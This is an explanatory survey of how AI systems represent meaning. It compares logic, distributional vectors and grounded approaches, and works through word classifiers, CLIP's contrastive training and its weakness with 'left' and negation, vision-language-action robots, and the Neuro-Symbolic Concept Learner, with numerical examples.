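# Neuro-symbolic modelling and grounded language learning as ways to better meaning representations in AI

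## What it means to represent meaning, and what text may leave out

A computer system that translates, answers questions or follows instructions needs some internal way to encode what words and sentences mean. Researchers call this encoding a semantic representation. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, build theirs mostly from text. In training, a model receives a piece of text, predicts the next word, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. This process gives it information about cups, colours and hands only through words.

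Researchers in two programmes hold that learning meaning from text alone leaves something out. Grounded language learning ties words to perception and action, so that a system is trained on the word "red" together with red things. Neural networks are made of simple numerical units whose connections change with training, and neuro-symbolic modelling combines what they learn with explicit structure, such as a program, a logic or a grammar. Proponents of both approaches promise "better" or "more realistic" representations of meaning, and much of the disagreement over whether they succeed comes from people using those words for different things.

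### One sentence, three representations

Take the sentence "The red cup is left of the plate." Formal semantics translates it into logic. Leaving aside the difference between "the" and "a", the translation is:

∃x ∃y (Red(x) ∧ Cup(x) ∧ Plate(y) ∧ LeftOf(x, y))

∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". Red, Cup, Plate and LeftOf are predicates, functions that return true or false for an object or, for LeftOf, a pair of objects. *Invitation to formal semantics* (Coppock and Champollion, 2025) calls this kind of account compositional and model-theoretic. It is compositional because the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts and how they combine. It is model-theoretic because one checks the formula against a model, a list of objects and the predicates true of each.

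Logic handles structure very well. Swapping x and y in the last predicate makes the formula describe a different arrangement of the table. The original formula entails "There is a cup" and, with one extra rule linking LeftOf to RightOf, "The plate is right of the cup." But as *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (2013) points out, someone must write the rules that turn English into logic or find a way for a machine to learn them.

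A larger gap is that the formula doesn't specify which objects make the predicate Red true, an omission that Kennington and Schlangen (2025) stress in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* A programmer can enter "cup number one is red" in a database, but then the programmer, not the system, has judged the colour. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) reports that when he asks his students what "red" means, they offer "a colour", then wavelengths, hexadecimal codes or the cells of the eye. Small children can pick out red things without knowing any of this.

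Distributional semantics starts from the other end. It derives a word's meaning from the contexts in which the word occurs, on the observation, which linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings turn up in similar company. The simplest version only counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take words from Wikipedia and tally which other words appear nearby:

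| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can treat as an arrow in space. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and |v| is the length of the arrow. With counts like these, the result ranges from 0 (no shared contexts) to 1 (the same proportions throughout). "Information" and "digital" score 0.996, while "information" and "cherry" score 0.018. Later methods learn shorter vectors by prediction instead of counting, and large language models compute a new vector for each word in each sentence. Kennington still classes such models as distributional, because they learn what words mean from how text uses them.

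Unlike logic, this method needs no hand-written rules, only a great deal of text, and it can measure how similar two words are. In logic, Cup and Mug are simply two different names. People also judge similarity by degrees. In one dataset that Jurafsky and Martin quote, raters using a scale from 0 to 10 gave "vanish" and "disappear" 9.8 and "hole" and "agreement" 0.3.

But words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026), a course lecture, gives the example of "hot" and "cold", which both fit "The water was ___". The same should be true of "left" and "right", and the meaning of "The plate is left of the red cup" depends on the difference between them. Simple models that add up word vectors also lose word order, so they give that sentence the same total as "The cup is left of the red plate." Large language models do take word order into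 account, so how reliably they combine the parts is an empirical question.

Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, observe that the vector for "cat" summarises occurrences of the word, not encounters with cats. A concept of the animal includes fur and four legs, while a concept of the word includes its being a common noun and rhyming with "hat". They do not consider this a defect, because they hold that speakers, not words, refer to things, so word vectors should not be expected to supply truth conditions. That may be right as a theory of what words mean in general, but a robot told to fetch the cup still needs some way to link the phrase "the cup" to a particular object.

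Grounded semantics links words to things seen and done. In one simple form, which Kennington and Schlangen favour, each word is a classifier, a small learned function that takes an object's visual features and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits. An object's score for "the red cup" is the product of its scores for "red" and "cup". An object that scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "cup" gets 0.72, while a tomato that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09. Classifiers also handle "left" easily, although the word is awkward for a method that counts neighbouring words. An early classifier of this type learned from screen coordinates alone whether a point lay to the left or the right of the centre.

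Multiplying scores is a crude way to combine word meanings, though, and Kennington and Schlangen identify composition as the main weakness, since each classifier is trained largely independently of the surrounding words. Abstract words are also difficult to ground, because a photograph of a polling station shows only one aspect of "democracy". Engineers have mostly worked with vision, leaving touch, smell, muscle memory and emotion largely untried.

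### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the trouble with Red in the formula in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about symbol systems, in which a machine manipulates arbitrary tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as being about something. Harnad asked how that interpretation could be intrinsic to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

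Harnad's example is a learner who has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "zebra" consists of the characters for "horse" and "stripes", and the entries for those consist of further characters, so the learner is stuck on what Harnad called a merry-go-round and never connects any of the characters to a zebra. For someone who already speaks another language, learning Chinese this way is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of a first language and experience of the world. For someone who must learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, Harnad thought it impossible, and he held that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in about the same position. A footnote extends the claim to the entire body of Chinese-language literature, which he thought would help the learner no more than the dictionary. The example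 appeals to intuition and proves nothing by itself, and philosophers and computer scientists still argue over whether it applies to models that have learned from large amounts of text.

Harnad also sketched a way off the merry-go-round, in three layers:

- *Iconic representations* are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. They suffice for telling two inputs apart.
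- *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything one might confuse with them. With these a system can name a horse on sight, and Harnad proposed that a neural network could learn them.
- *Symbolic representations* combine names that already have such a footing. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, then "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes" inherits the grounding, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise the first one.

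Harnad's sketch already contains both neuro-symbolic modelling and grounded language learning. He reasoned that a symbol system alone has no connection between symbols and things, while a network alone cannot combine names systematically, so each could make up for what the other lacks. He wrote that the grounding problem concerned models of the mind, not AI in general, because if symbols alone performed as well as an engineer wanted, there would be no reason to demand that they mean anything to the machine. He did suspect that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

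Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that tying a word to a sensory representation only links one internal state to another, and leaves open what makes the sensory state *about* horses. Harnad's reply, in effect, was that the sensory state has a causal link to horses, since horses cause the images and a history of dealing with horses shapes the detector. Yet he granted that an icon alone no more means a horse than a camera's image does. Much therefore depends on whether the right kind of causal history is enough to give the sensory state its meaning.

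Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: a link from representations to the world, a link to sensory and motor states, links among words, the common understanding that two speakers build in conversation, and a link to a store of facts. They consider the link to the world the crucial one, and they ask Harnad's question about neural networks, which he had thought exempt. A language model that turns vectors into other vectors seems to face the same problem as a program that turns symbols into other symbols, although they argue that some models can escape it.

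Roboticists have raised a different objection. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey of robots that form their own categories, calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it inherits the view that intelligence is the manipulation of ready-made symbols. The survey also mentions a paper by Luc Steels titled "The symbol grounding problem has been solved", but the dispute continued after that paper.

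### Four things "more realistic" can mean

A claim that one representation of meaning is more realistic than another can rest on any of four properties.

*Reference* means that words pick out the right things. Given a photograph of a crowded table and the example sentence, a system should find the particular cup and plate that the sentence refers to.

*Composition* means that parts combine correctly. The system should treat "The red cup is left of the plate" and "The cup is left of the red plate" as different claims, even though they contain the same words.

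*Human likeness* means that the representation resembles the one people have. Cups should be closer to mugs than to forks, and a description that people find odd should also come out as odd.

The representation supports *action*. A robot given the sentence as an instruction should leave the red cup standing to the left of the plate.

A system can capture some aspects of meaning without others. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed English commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, and answered questions about it. Within that world, it could link words to objects, interpret combinations of words, and act on them. But Winograd had fixed by hand what "red" and "block" corresponded to, he did not design the program to represent meaning as people do, and its words were not linked to anything outside the simulation. By contrast, word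 vectors learned from text can approximate human ratings of similarity, but they don't link words to objects.

Even a system that connects words to the right things in the world can fail to use them as people do. *Grounding Language in Perception* (Cangelosi, Coventry and colleagues) describes earlier experiments in which people judged pictures of a man with an umbrella in the rain. Whether the umbrella kept the man dry predicted how acceptable people found "over" and "under" better than its position did, while position was the better predictor for "above" and "below". A system that located every umbrella perfectly could therefore still judge "over" differently from people.

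The same group built a neural network to imitate such judgements. They used 216 short films of a teapot in various positions above a dish, plate or bowl, in which the liquid landed in the container, missed it, or was absent. People had rated how well "over", "under", "above" and "below" described each film. The network's error on the four words was 0.05 for films not used in training, compared with 0.044 for the training films. This is a close fit to human usage, but it covers only four words and one kind of scene, and the vision component could not yet separate the objects without help.

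### Models and measures

A text-only model is a language model that has learned from text without images, sound or action. One example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of billions of words. A vision-language model has learned from images and text together. GPT-4, for example, can answer a question about a photograph.

The strongest public models of late 2026 take images as well as text. The most pressing practical question is therefore what perception and explicit structure each add to a model's grasp of meaning, rather than whether words alone are enough. Image input alone does not answer this. As Kennington and Schlangen note, most vision-language models combine text and images only at a later stage of processing, so the model's basic vector for "red" may be learned from text alone.

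Two measures recur in the research on this question. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

If a model gives "plate" a probability of 1/8 after "The red cup is left of the", the surprisal is 3 bits; a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Lower surprisal means the model predicted the word better. Surprisal takes little compute and works for any word, but it measures only how well a model predicts text. A model can predict "plate" from patterns in writing without being able to find a plate on a table.

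Representational similarity analysis compares two systems, such as a model and a group of people, whose internal states have nothing obvious in common. The researcher records how similar each pair of items is for each system, using the same items for both, and correlates the two tables. Suppose people rate the similarity of cup and mug 9 out of 10, cup and plate 5, and mug and plate 4, while a model's cosines for the same pairs are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation is almost 1, although ratings and cosines are on different scales. Real studies use far more items, since three pairs can line up by luck. A high correlation is evidence that the model relates the items to one another as people do, but not evidence of reference, because the tables record only similarities between items, and a system can get all of those right without connecting any of the words to an object.

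## How grounded language learning ties words to perception and action

Grounded learning needs examples that pair words with something other than words, such as an object on a table, a whole photograph, or the change an action causes. The choice of pairing matters because training can ground a word only if misinterpreting it makes the system's predictions worse. Nouns meet this condition in almost any such data, but words such as "left", "not" and "the" often don't.

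### One classifier per word

The simplest method is the one already described, with a separate classifier for each word. In the version that Kennington and Schlangen (2015) set out in *Simple Learning and Compositional Application of Perceptually Grounded Word Meanings*, the function for "red" is

p_red(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is a list of an object's visual features, w holds one weight per feature, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

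In an invented example, the features are the amounts of red, green and blue light an object reflects, and training has produced w = (6, −4, −4) and b = −1. A red cup with x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) scores 5.4 − 0.4 − 0.8 − 1 = 3.2, and σ(3.2) is about 0.96. A white plate with x = (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) reflects just as much red light but scores 5.4 − 3.6 − 3.6 − 1 = −2.8, and σ(−2.8) is about 0.06.

Training finds the weights by minimising a loss. Each object that someone has called red adds −ln p_red(x) to the loss, and each counterexample adds −ln(1 − p_red(x)). The cup therefore adds 0.04 and the plate 0.06. Had the plate scored 0.96, it would have added 3.2, and training would have shifted the weights to reduce that loss.

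To collect training examples, Kennington and Schlangen sat nine volunteers in front of a table with 36 puzzle pieces and asked them to describe, in German, whichever piece a screen had marked. Each word of a description became a positive example for the marked piece and a negative example for another piece chosen at random from the same scene. The negative examples assume that the words fit no other piece on the table. This is often false for a word like "red", but the method only needs it to be true more often than not.

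Relation words such as "left of" get classifiers too, but these take a pair of objects, and their features are things like the distance between the two and which one is further left. To find the referent of "the red cup left of the plate", the system scores each candidate *a* against every possible landmark *b*:

score(a) = P(a | red cup) × Σ_b P(a, b | left of) × P(b | plate)

Suppose there is one plate with a red cup on each side, and the two cups match "red cup" equally well, so each starts with a score of 0.5. If the left cup and the plate score 0.9 for "left of", and the right cup and the plate score 0.1, multiplying gives the left cup 0.45 and the right cup 0.05. In the experiment, the camera software detected 32 pieces on average, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. On descriptions that mentioned a landmark, the system picked the right piece 42% of the time without relation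 classifiers, and 65% of the time with them and some extra training data for the other words.

Formal semanticists distinguish a word's intension, the rule that determines what it applies to in any situation, from its extension, the things it applies to in the current situation. In this method, the classifier is the intension, and its scores for the objects on the table, rescaled to add up to 1, are the extension. The method treats "the" as an instruction to pick the object with the highest score.

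Because the classifier p_red takes an object and returns an answer, it can serve as the predicate Red in a logical formula. A program can round 0.96 to true and 0.06 to false and then evaluate the formula, or it can compute with the probabilities.

The classifier links a word to objects but does little else. For example, a system can't infer from p_red that something red all over isn't green. People also learn many words by being told about them. Kennington and Schlangen (2025) describe a proposal by Schlangen to keep a "concept file" for each word, containing a classifier, definitions and distributional information. A system could then learn a word from its definition alone, as in Harnad's zebra example.

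*Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model* (Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington, 2015) extended the method from puzzle pieces, an easy case, to ordinary photographs. It replaced hand-picked colour values with 1,024 numbers from a neural network that already recognised object categories, plus seven numbers for an object's position and size. In one collection, where players had described objects to each other in a game, the method found the right object 65% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random and 73% for the best rival system of the time, a more complex network.

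Schlangen and colleagues scored 793 individual word classifiers on average precision, which is 1 when a classifier ranks everything the word fits above everything it doesn't. The mean was 0.73, and the 155 best were almost all concrete nouns such as "giraffe" and "mug". Colour words averaged 0.6 and position words 0.54. The researchers suspected that the cause was the borrowed network, which had been trained to distinguish categories, not attributes. If so, the weakness with colours comes from the network's features rather than from the use of classifiers, and the "red" classifier in the worked example, which takes colour values as input, would not share it.

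Other failures do come from the idea itself. Given "second person from left", the system chose the leftmost person, because multiplying scores for "second", "person" and "left" involves no counting. Negation ("the cross that's not red") and quantifiers ("all the red objects") need an operation on the scores. A classifier for "not" would have to find visual features shared by the things called "not". Researchers have to write such operations by hand, as they did for "the".

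### Matching pictures to captions

Training a classifier for "cup" requires someone to label the cups in its training pictures. The web has billions of captioned pictures without such labels, and contrastive learning uses them by training a model only to match each picture with its caption. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

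CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into one vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into another vector of the same length, so that one can take the cosine between them. Training runs in batches of N pairs. Write s_ij for the cosine between image i and caption j. The loss, known as InfoNCE, is

L_image = −(1/N) Σ_i ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

L_text = −(1/N) Σ_i ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji / τ) ]

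L = (L_image + L_text) / 2

L_image measures how well the model picks out the right caption for each image, and L_text measures how well it picks out the right image for each caption. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and CLIP learns it along with its other parameters.

Here is a batch of two, with invented similarities:

| | "a red cup" | "a blue plate" |
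|---|---|---|
| photograph of a red cup | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| photograph of a blue plate | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With τ = 0.1 the four entries become 3, 1, 2 and 2.5. For the cup photograph, the right caption receives e^3 / (e^3 + e^1) = 0.88 of the probability, a loss of −ln 0.88 = 0.13. For the plate photograph, it receives e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^2) = 0.62, a loss of 0.47. L_image is the mean of these losses, 0.30. Down the columns, the right photographs receive 0.73 and 0.82, with losses of 0.31 and 0.20, so L_text is 0.26. The total loss, the mean of L_image and L_text, is 0.28. Guessing, with four equal similarities, would give a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the entries on the diagonal and lower the others. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so guessing is much harder, with a loss of 10.4, and the pressure to tell captions apart is correspondingly stronger.

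CLIP is closely related to the word classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies an image vector by a vector of weights and adds up the products. CLIP does the same with the vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a cup", so its text encoder in effect produces a classifier for any phrase. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP chose the right category name for 76.2% of photographs without having trained on any of the test's 1.28 million labelled examples. An earlier system of the same kind scored 11.5%. OpenAI also trained both encoders from scratch, so images shaped CLIP's word representations from the start. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025), for example, applies the same loss to far smaller and more natural data, video from cameras that three small children wore.

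The weakness is that the loss rarely requires the text encoder to represent word order. Suppose the encoder ignored order, so that "The cup is left of the plate" and "The plate is left of the cup" had identical vectors. If both captions were in one batch, the model could only guess between them. But a random batch from the web almost never contains the reversed caption, and among thousands of captions about dogs and beaches, "cup" and "plate" are enough to match the caption to its image. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes treating a caption as an unordered collection of words as a strategy that suffices for a low loss.

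Captions also leave things out. Someone who posts a picture of a cat and a dog has no reason to write which is on the left. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION, a public collection of about two billion captioned images, for spatial terms and checked samples by hand. They estimated that 0.1% of its captions describe a spatial relation that the picture shows, while 3.2% contain the word "black". CLIP models of five sizes trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% on a test with four possible relations (on, under, left of, right of), where guessing scores 25%. Larger models did no better than small ones.

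The CLIP models scored between 11.5% and 13.2% on negation, below the 25% expected by chance. Each item offered four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", and for three of them the object had the named attribute. A model that ignores "not" will prefer those three. The scores are what one would expect if "not" had almost no effect on the text vector.

CLIP's image and text vectors each encode which colour goes with which object, but they do so in different ways, so the cosine between them misses this information. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) showed CLIP computer-generated scenes with two objects and asked it to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. Its accuracy on three datasets was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, where chance is 0.5. They then trained probes, which are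 simple linear classifiers, on the image vectors alone to name the colour of a given object out of eight. These reached 0.96 on one of the datasets, and probes on the text vectors reached 1.00. Applying a single linear transformation to the text vectors recovered much of the accuracy lost in matching images to captions.

Results for "left" and "right" are more mixed. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, examined ten contrastive models. On clean photographs of two objects, a probe could identify the object on the left from the image vector with an accuracy between 0.77 and 0.99, yet the models' own caption scores were at chance. To test whether poor phrasing was the cause, they tried a million captions, but nine of the ten models stayed near chance. In a second set of images, they pasted two objects on a plain background and varied only the arrangement. The image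 vector encoded whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine models no probe could identify which object was on which side. The image encoder's separate vectors for small patches of the image still held this information, but it was lost when the encoder pooled them into a single vector. Probes on the pooled vector were also at chance on cluttered photographs.

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. The models' failure on the captions is more telling about meaning, because it shows that nothing in the vector for "left" connects the word to the side of the picture where an object appears. If grounding a word means linking it to what it refers to, most of these models have grounded "cup" and "plate" but not "left".

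Researchers disagree about whether better training would fix this. The 2022 study *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* built a test of more than 50,000 cases and found that a simple change to contrastive training raised scores significantly. Such changes usually add near-miss captions, such as the reversed one, to each batch. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch, some only on captions that state a relation, and fine-tuned three others, but the ordinary caption score still did not distinguish left from right. They also point out that a model can solve many such tests without using the picture, for instance because the wrong captions sound odd. Their own controls rule out this shortcut, and I expect it explains at least part of the 2022 study's gain.

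### Feeding pictures into a language model

Chatbots that accept images mostly use a different design, which starts from a finished text-only model. A vision encoder, often the image half of a contrastive model, cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels in patches of 14 by 14 gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A small network, the connector, converts each of them to the length of the language model's word vectors. The converted vectors then go into the input sequence ahead of the text, as if they were 576 extra words, and the model predicts the text that follows:

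L = −(1/T) Σ_t ln P(w_t | v_1, …, v_m, w_1, …, w_(t−1))

The v's are the image vectors and the w's are the T words of the text. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the model's average surprisal when the context includes the image.

Suppose the text is "The cup is red", and that without the picture the model gives "red" a probability of 1/8 after "The cup is", a surprisal of 3 bits. If the picture raises the probability to 1/2, the surprisal falls to 1 bit, and training strengthens whatever connections produced the improvement. The model learns much less from "The banana is yellow", since it could predict "yellow" from text alone. The same is true of most occurrences of "the" and "of".

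Models learn relation words better by predicting the next word of a caption from an image than by contrastive training. After "The cup is to the", the text alone makes "left" and "right" about equally likely, so a model that ignores the image has a loss of about one bit on that word. The model also receives the image's patch vectors separately, so it can use information that pooling would have destroyed.

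Kamath and colleagues' scores fit this account. On the four-way spatial test where CLIP scored near 25%, models from 2023 and 2024 that generate text about an image ranged from 37.6% for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, to 98.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Negation remained the hardest skill for nearly all of them, with a best score of 64.7%. These models also differ from CLIP in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Data clearly matters. LLaVA-1.5 learned partly from descriptions written by GPT-4, some of which had "left" where the picture showed "right". In a more controlled experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained the larger LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 further examples. Its counting score made a small gain, from 49.8% to 54.4%, when 39% of those examples involved counting, and reached 50.7% when only 6.9% did.

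Does any of this change how the model represents the word "red"? That depends on which weights the developers allow to change.

If researchers train only the connector that passes images to a language model and freeze the rest, the language model itself does not change. The connector learns to turn patches of a picture of a red cup into vectors that the model can already handle, and the model may then describe the cup correctly. But the stored vector for "red" and every layer that processes it stay the same. Given a prompt without a picture, the model computes the same probabilities as the text-only model it came from, so no text-only test could distinguish the two.

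If the developers also train the language model, its word representations can change. LLaVA-1.5's developers first trained the connector alone, then trained it together with the language model, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. Even then, the model's representation of "red" was first learned from billions of sentences, and a comparatively short period of training on images adjusts it. The change may be slight, or it may damage something the model had learned from text. Kennington has tried the reverse order, using image classifiers to set a model's initial word vectors.

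The connector can therefore let a system link words to the things they refer to without changing its vocabulary. That may be enough for a model that only has to find the red cup in a photograph. If seeing is also meant to improve the model's understanding of "cup" in ordinary text, its weights must be able to change, and there must be evidence that the change helped.

### Learning from actions and their consequences

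The verb "open" describes a change, so a learner needs to see a door before and after it opens. A photograph of an open door isn't enough, because the door may have stood open all day.

A system can learn from change by predicting it. Given the current state s_t and a description of an action a, it computes a prediction ŝ_(t+1) = f(s_t, a) and adjusts itself to reduce the difference between that prediction and the actual next state. Suppose a cup is at position 3 on a table, a plate is at position 5, and the action is "move the cup to the right of the plate". A system that has "right" backwards will predict that the cup ends up around position 3 when it actually ends up at 7, and this error is direct evidence about what "right" means.

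Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, build this into a small language model. Each example consists of an image from before an action, a sentence describing the action, and an image from after it. In some examples the model predicts the sentence from the two images. In others it predicts the later image from the earlier one and the sentence, or the earlier from the later. It predicts a vector for each image patch rather than individual pixels, and an InfoNCE loss scores how well that vector picks out the true patch among all the others in the batch. This loss is added to the word loss. The benefit was mainly for verbs that name a result, such as "open" and "slice", rather than for nouns. Two still images show little about the manner of a movement, so they would probably not help much in distinguishing "wipe" from "scrub".

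Prediction doesn't require the system to act, but when it does act, people can teach it in several ways. They can name things as they come up. Kennington and Schlangen mention a robot that used word classifiers and could often learn a word from one use and several camera frames of the object. People can also give a reward, a number that measures how well the system carried out an instruction, and let it try actions until the expected total reward is as high as possible. A third way is to show the system what to do.

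Rewards, like contrastive batches, don't train a system to use a word if it can succeed without it. If the instruction is "Put the red cup to the left of the plate" and the table always holds just one cup, a system that ignores "red" earns the same reward as one that uses it. The word affects the reward only when the table also holds a cup of another color, such as blue.

Demonstrations are the usual method for robots. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and the system learns to reproduce the movements:

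L = (1/T) Σ_t |â_t − a_t|

a_t is what the person made the robot do at step t, and â_t is the system's output. If the person turned a joint by 0.25 radians and the system says 0.30, that step adds 0.05. The trouble with imitation is that small errors lead the robot into positions that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger ones. Corrections help here. In a method called DAgger, people supply the right movement for the situations in which the robot has actually ended up, and training continues with those examples included.

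Vision-language-action models apply this at scale, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) explain in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* that developers usually begin with large pretrained vision and language models and attach a module that produces robot commands. They then train on triples of images, instruction and recorded movement. OpenVLA, for example, joins two vision encoders to a language model with 7 billion parameters and was trained on nearly a million demonstrations. Its original version produced each movement one token at a time and managed only 3 to 5 commands a second. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, produces all the numbers at once and uses the loss above. Another model, π0, generates movements with a separate module about a tenth the size of its vision-language part and can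 issue up to 50 commands a second.

Starting from a vision-language model clearly helps with nouns, because the model can learn from web pictures what the named things look like, while the demonstrations teach the movements. RT-2, an earlier Google model, could attempt instructions about objects that never appeared in its demonstrations.

Frozen weights are an issue in these models too. RDT-1B, which has about a billion parameters, uses a frozen vision encoder and a frozen text encoder, T5-XXL, which was trained on text. When someone tells the robot to pick up the red cup, the model represents "red" with a vector learned from text, and training on a million demonstrations does not change that vector. Only the layers after the encoder learn how to respond to it. The robot may still reach for the right cup. Whether its representation of "red" is any more realistic as a result depends on whether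 one counts the whole system, from word to movement, or only the part that encodes the word.

A demonstration can ground verbs such as "fold" and "pour", and relations such as "into", because these words affect the movement. Zhang and colleagues also include a model called ACT, which takes no instructions and learns one task at a time. It was the steadiest of the four models they compared when conditions matched its training, so a robot can handle objects well without having connected any words to them. Evidence of that connection requires a scene in which different instructions call for different movements. Some words can't be grounded with the usual equipment. No recorded movement corresponds to "although", and the robots in this comparison received camera images and their joint positions, which are little help with "soft" or "heavy".

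## How neuro-symbolic systems join learned concepts to explicit structure

Word classifiers fail on "second person from left" because they cannot count, while an ordinary program can count but has no way to recognise a person. Neuro-symbolic systems use neural networks to link the input to concepts, which are named symbols such as Red and Left, and then use a program, a logic or a grammar to combine the concepts into an answer.

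Neuro-symbolic systems differ mainly in which parts they learn and which parts people write. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, for example, learns what its words refer to almost entirely from questions and answers.

### The parts of the Concept Learner

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in colour, size and material. The system answers questions about a scene in three stages: perception, parsing and execution.

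In the perception stage, a detector draws a box around each object. A second network turns each box into a list of features and adds features of the whole picture, since a close-up of an object doesn't reveal whether it is small or on the left. Further small networks, one for each attribute, convert the object's features into a colour vector, a shape vector and so on. Each concept is also a vector, and the system compares it with the object's vector for the matching attribute:

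P(object i is a cube) = σ((cos(shape(o_i), v_Cube) − γ) / τ)

Here o_i holds the features of object i, v_Cube is the learned vector for Cube, σ is the same function as in the word classifiers, and γ and τ are constants. For example, with the invented values γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, a cosine of 0.42 gives σ(2.2), or 0.90. For a relation such as Left, the system joins the features of two objects and compares the result with v_Left.

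This is close to a word classifier, with v_Cube in place of the word's weights, except that Cube is compared only with the shape vector. The object's colour should therefore not matter, provided the shape network ignores colour, which is not guaranteed. When the training scenes had cubes in four colours and cylinders in the other four, the system began to classify shapes by colour. Mao and colleagues avoided this by training the attribute networks beforehand and then freezing them.

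In the parsing stage, one network condenses the question into a vector, and another writes a program from the outside in. For "How many cubes are left of the green sphere?" it first picks Count, then works out what to count, and continues until it reaches Scene, which stands for all the objects:

Count(Filter(Relate(Unique(Filter(Scene, Green Sphere)), Left), Cube))

Hand-written rules replace each concept word with its type before parsing, so the parser receives something like "How many [object concept] are [relation] of the [object concept]?" It can therefore parse a question with an unfamiliar colour word if the rules list that word as an object concept.

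In the execution stage, the program runs on the scene. Its building blocks are 13 operations that the researchers wrote by hand. The system represents a set of objects as a soft mask, a list with one number per object for how probably that object belongs to the set. The main operations work on masks as follows:

| Operation | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter(set, Red) | the red members of the set | for each object, the smaller of its score in the set and its score for Red |
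| Unique(set) | the one object in the set | rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and the highest one dominates |
| Relate(object, Left) | everything left of the object | averages the Left scores over the possible landmarks, weighted by their probabilities |
| Union(set, set) | members of either set | the larger of the two scores |
| Exist(set) | whether the set has a member | the highest score in the set |
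| Count(set) | the number of members | the sum of the scores |

Unique does the job of "the". The system inserts it wherever an operation needs a single object.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a scene contains a green sphere in the middle, a red cube on its left and a green cube on its right, and the perception stage has produced these invented scores:

| | Sphere in the middle | Cube on the left | Cube on the right |
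|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sphere | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cube | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The score for Left is 0.9 for each pair in which the first object really is to the left of the second, 0.1 for each pair in which it is to the right, and 0 for an object paired with itself. The program then produces one mask after another:

| Step | Sphere in the middle | Cube on the left | Cube on the right |
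|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter: Green Sphere | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Unique | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Relate: Left | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Filter: Cube | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

Unique divides each score by one minus that score, which gives 9, 0.05 and 0.11, and then divides each result by their sum. Relate gives the left-hand cube a score of 0.89, which is 0.98 × 0.9 for being left of the sphere plus 0.01 × 0.9 for the slight chance that the right-hand cube is the landmark. Count adds up the last row and returns 1.00, the right answer.

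The sum includes 0.11 from two objects that don't belong in the set. Ten more objects at 0.1 each would bring the count to 2. Soft masks are mainly useful for training, after which one can round every intermediate result to yes or no.

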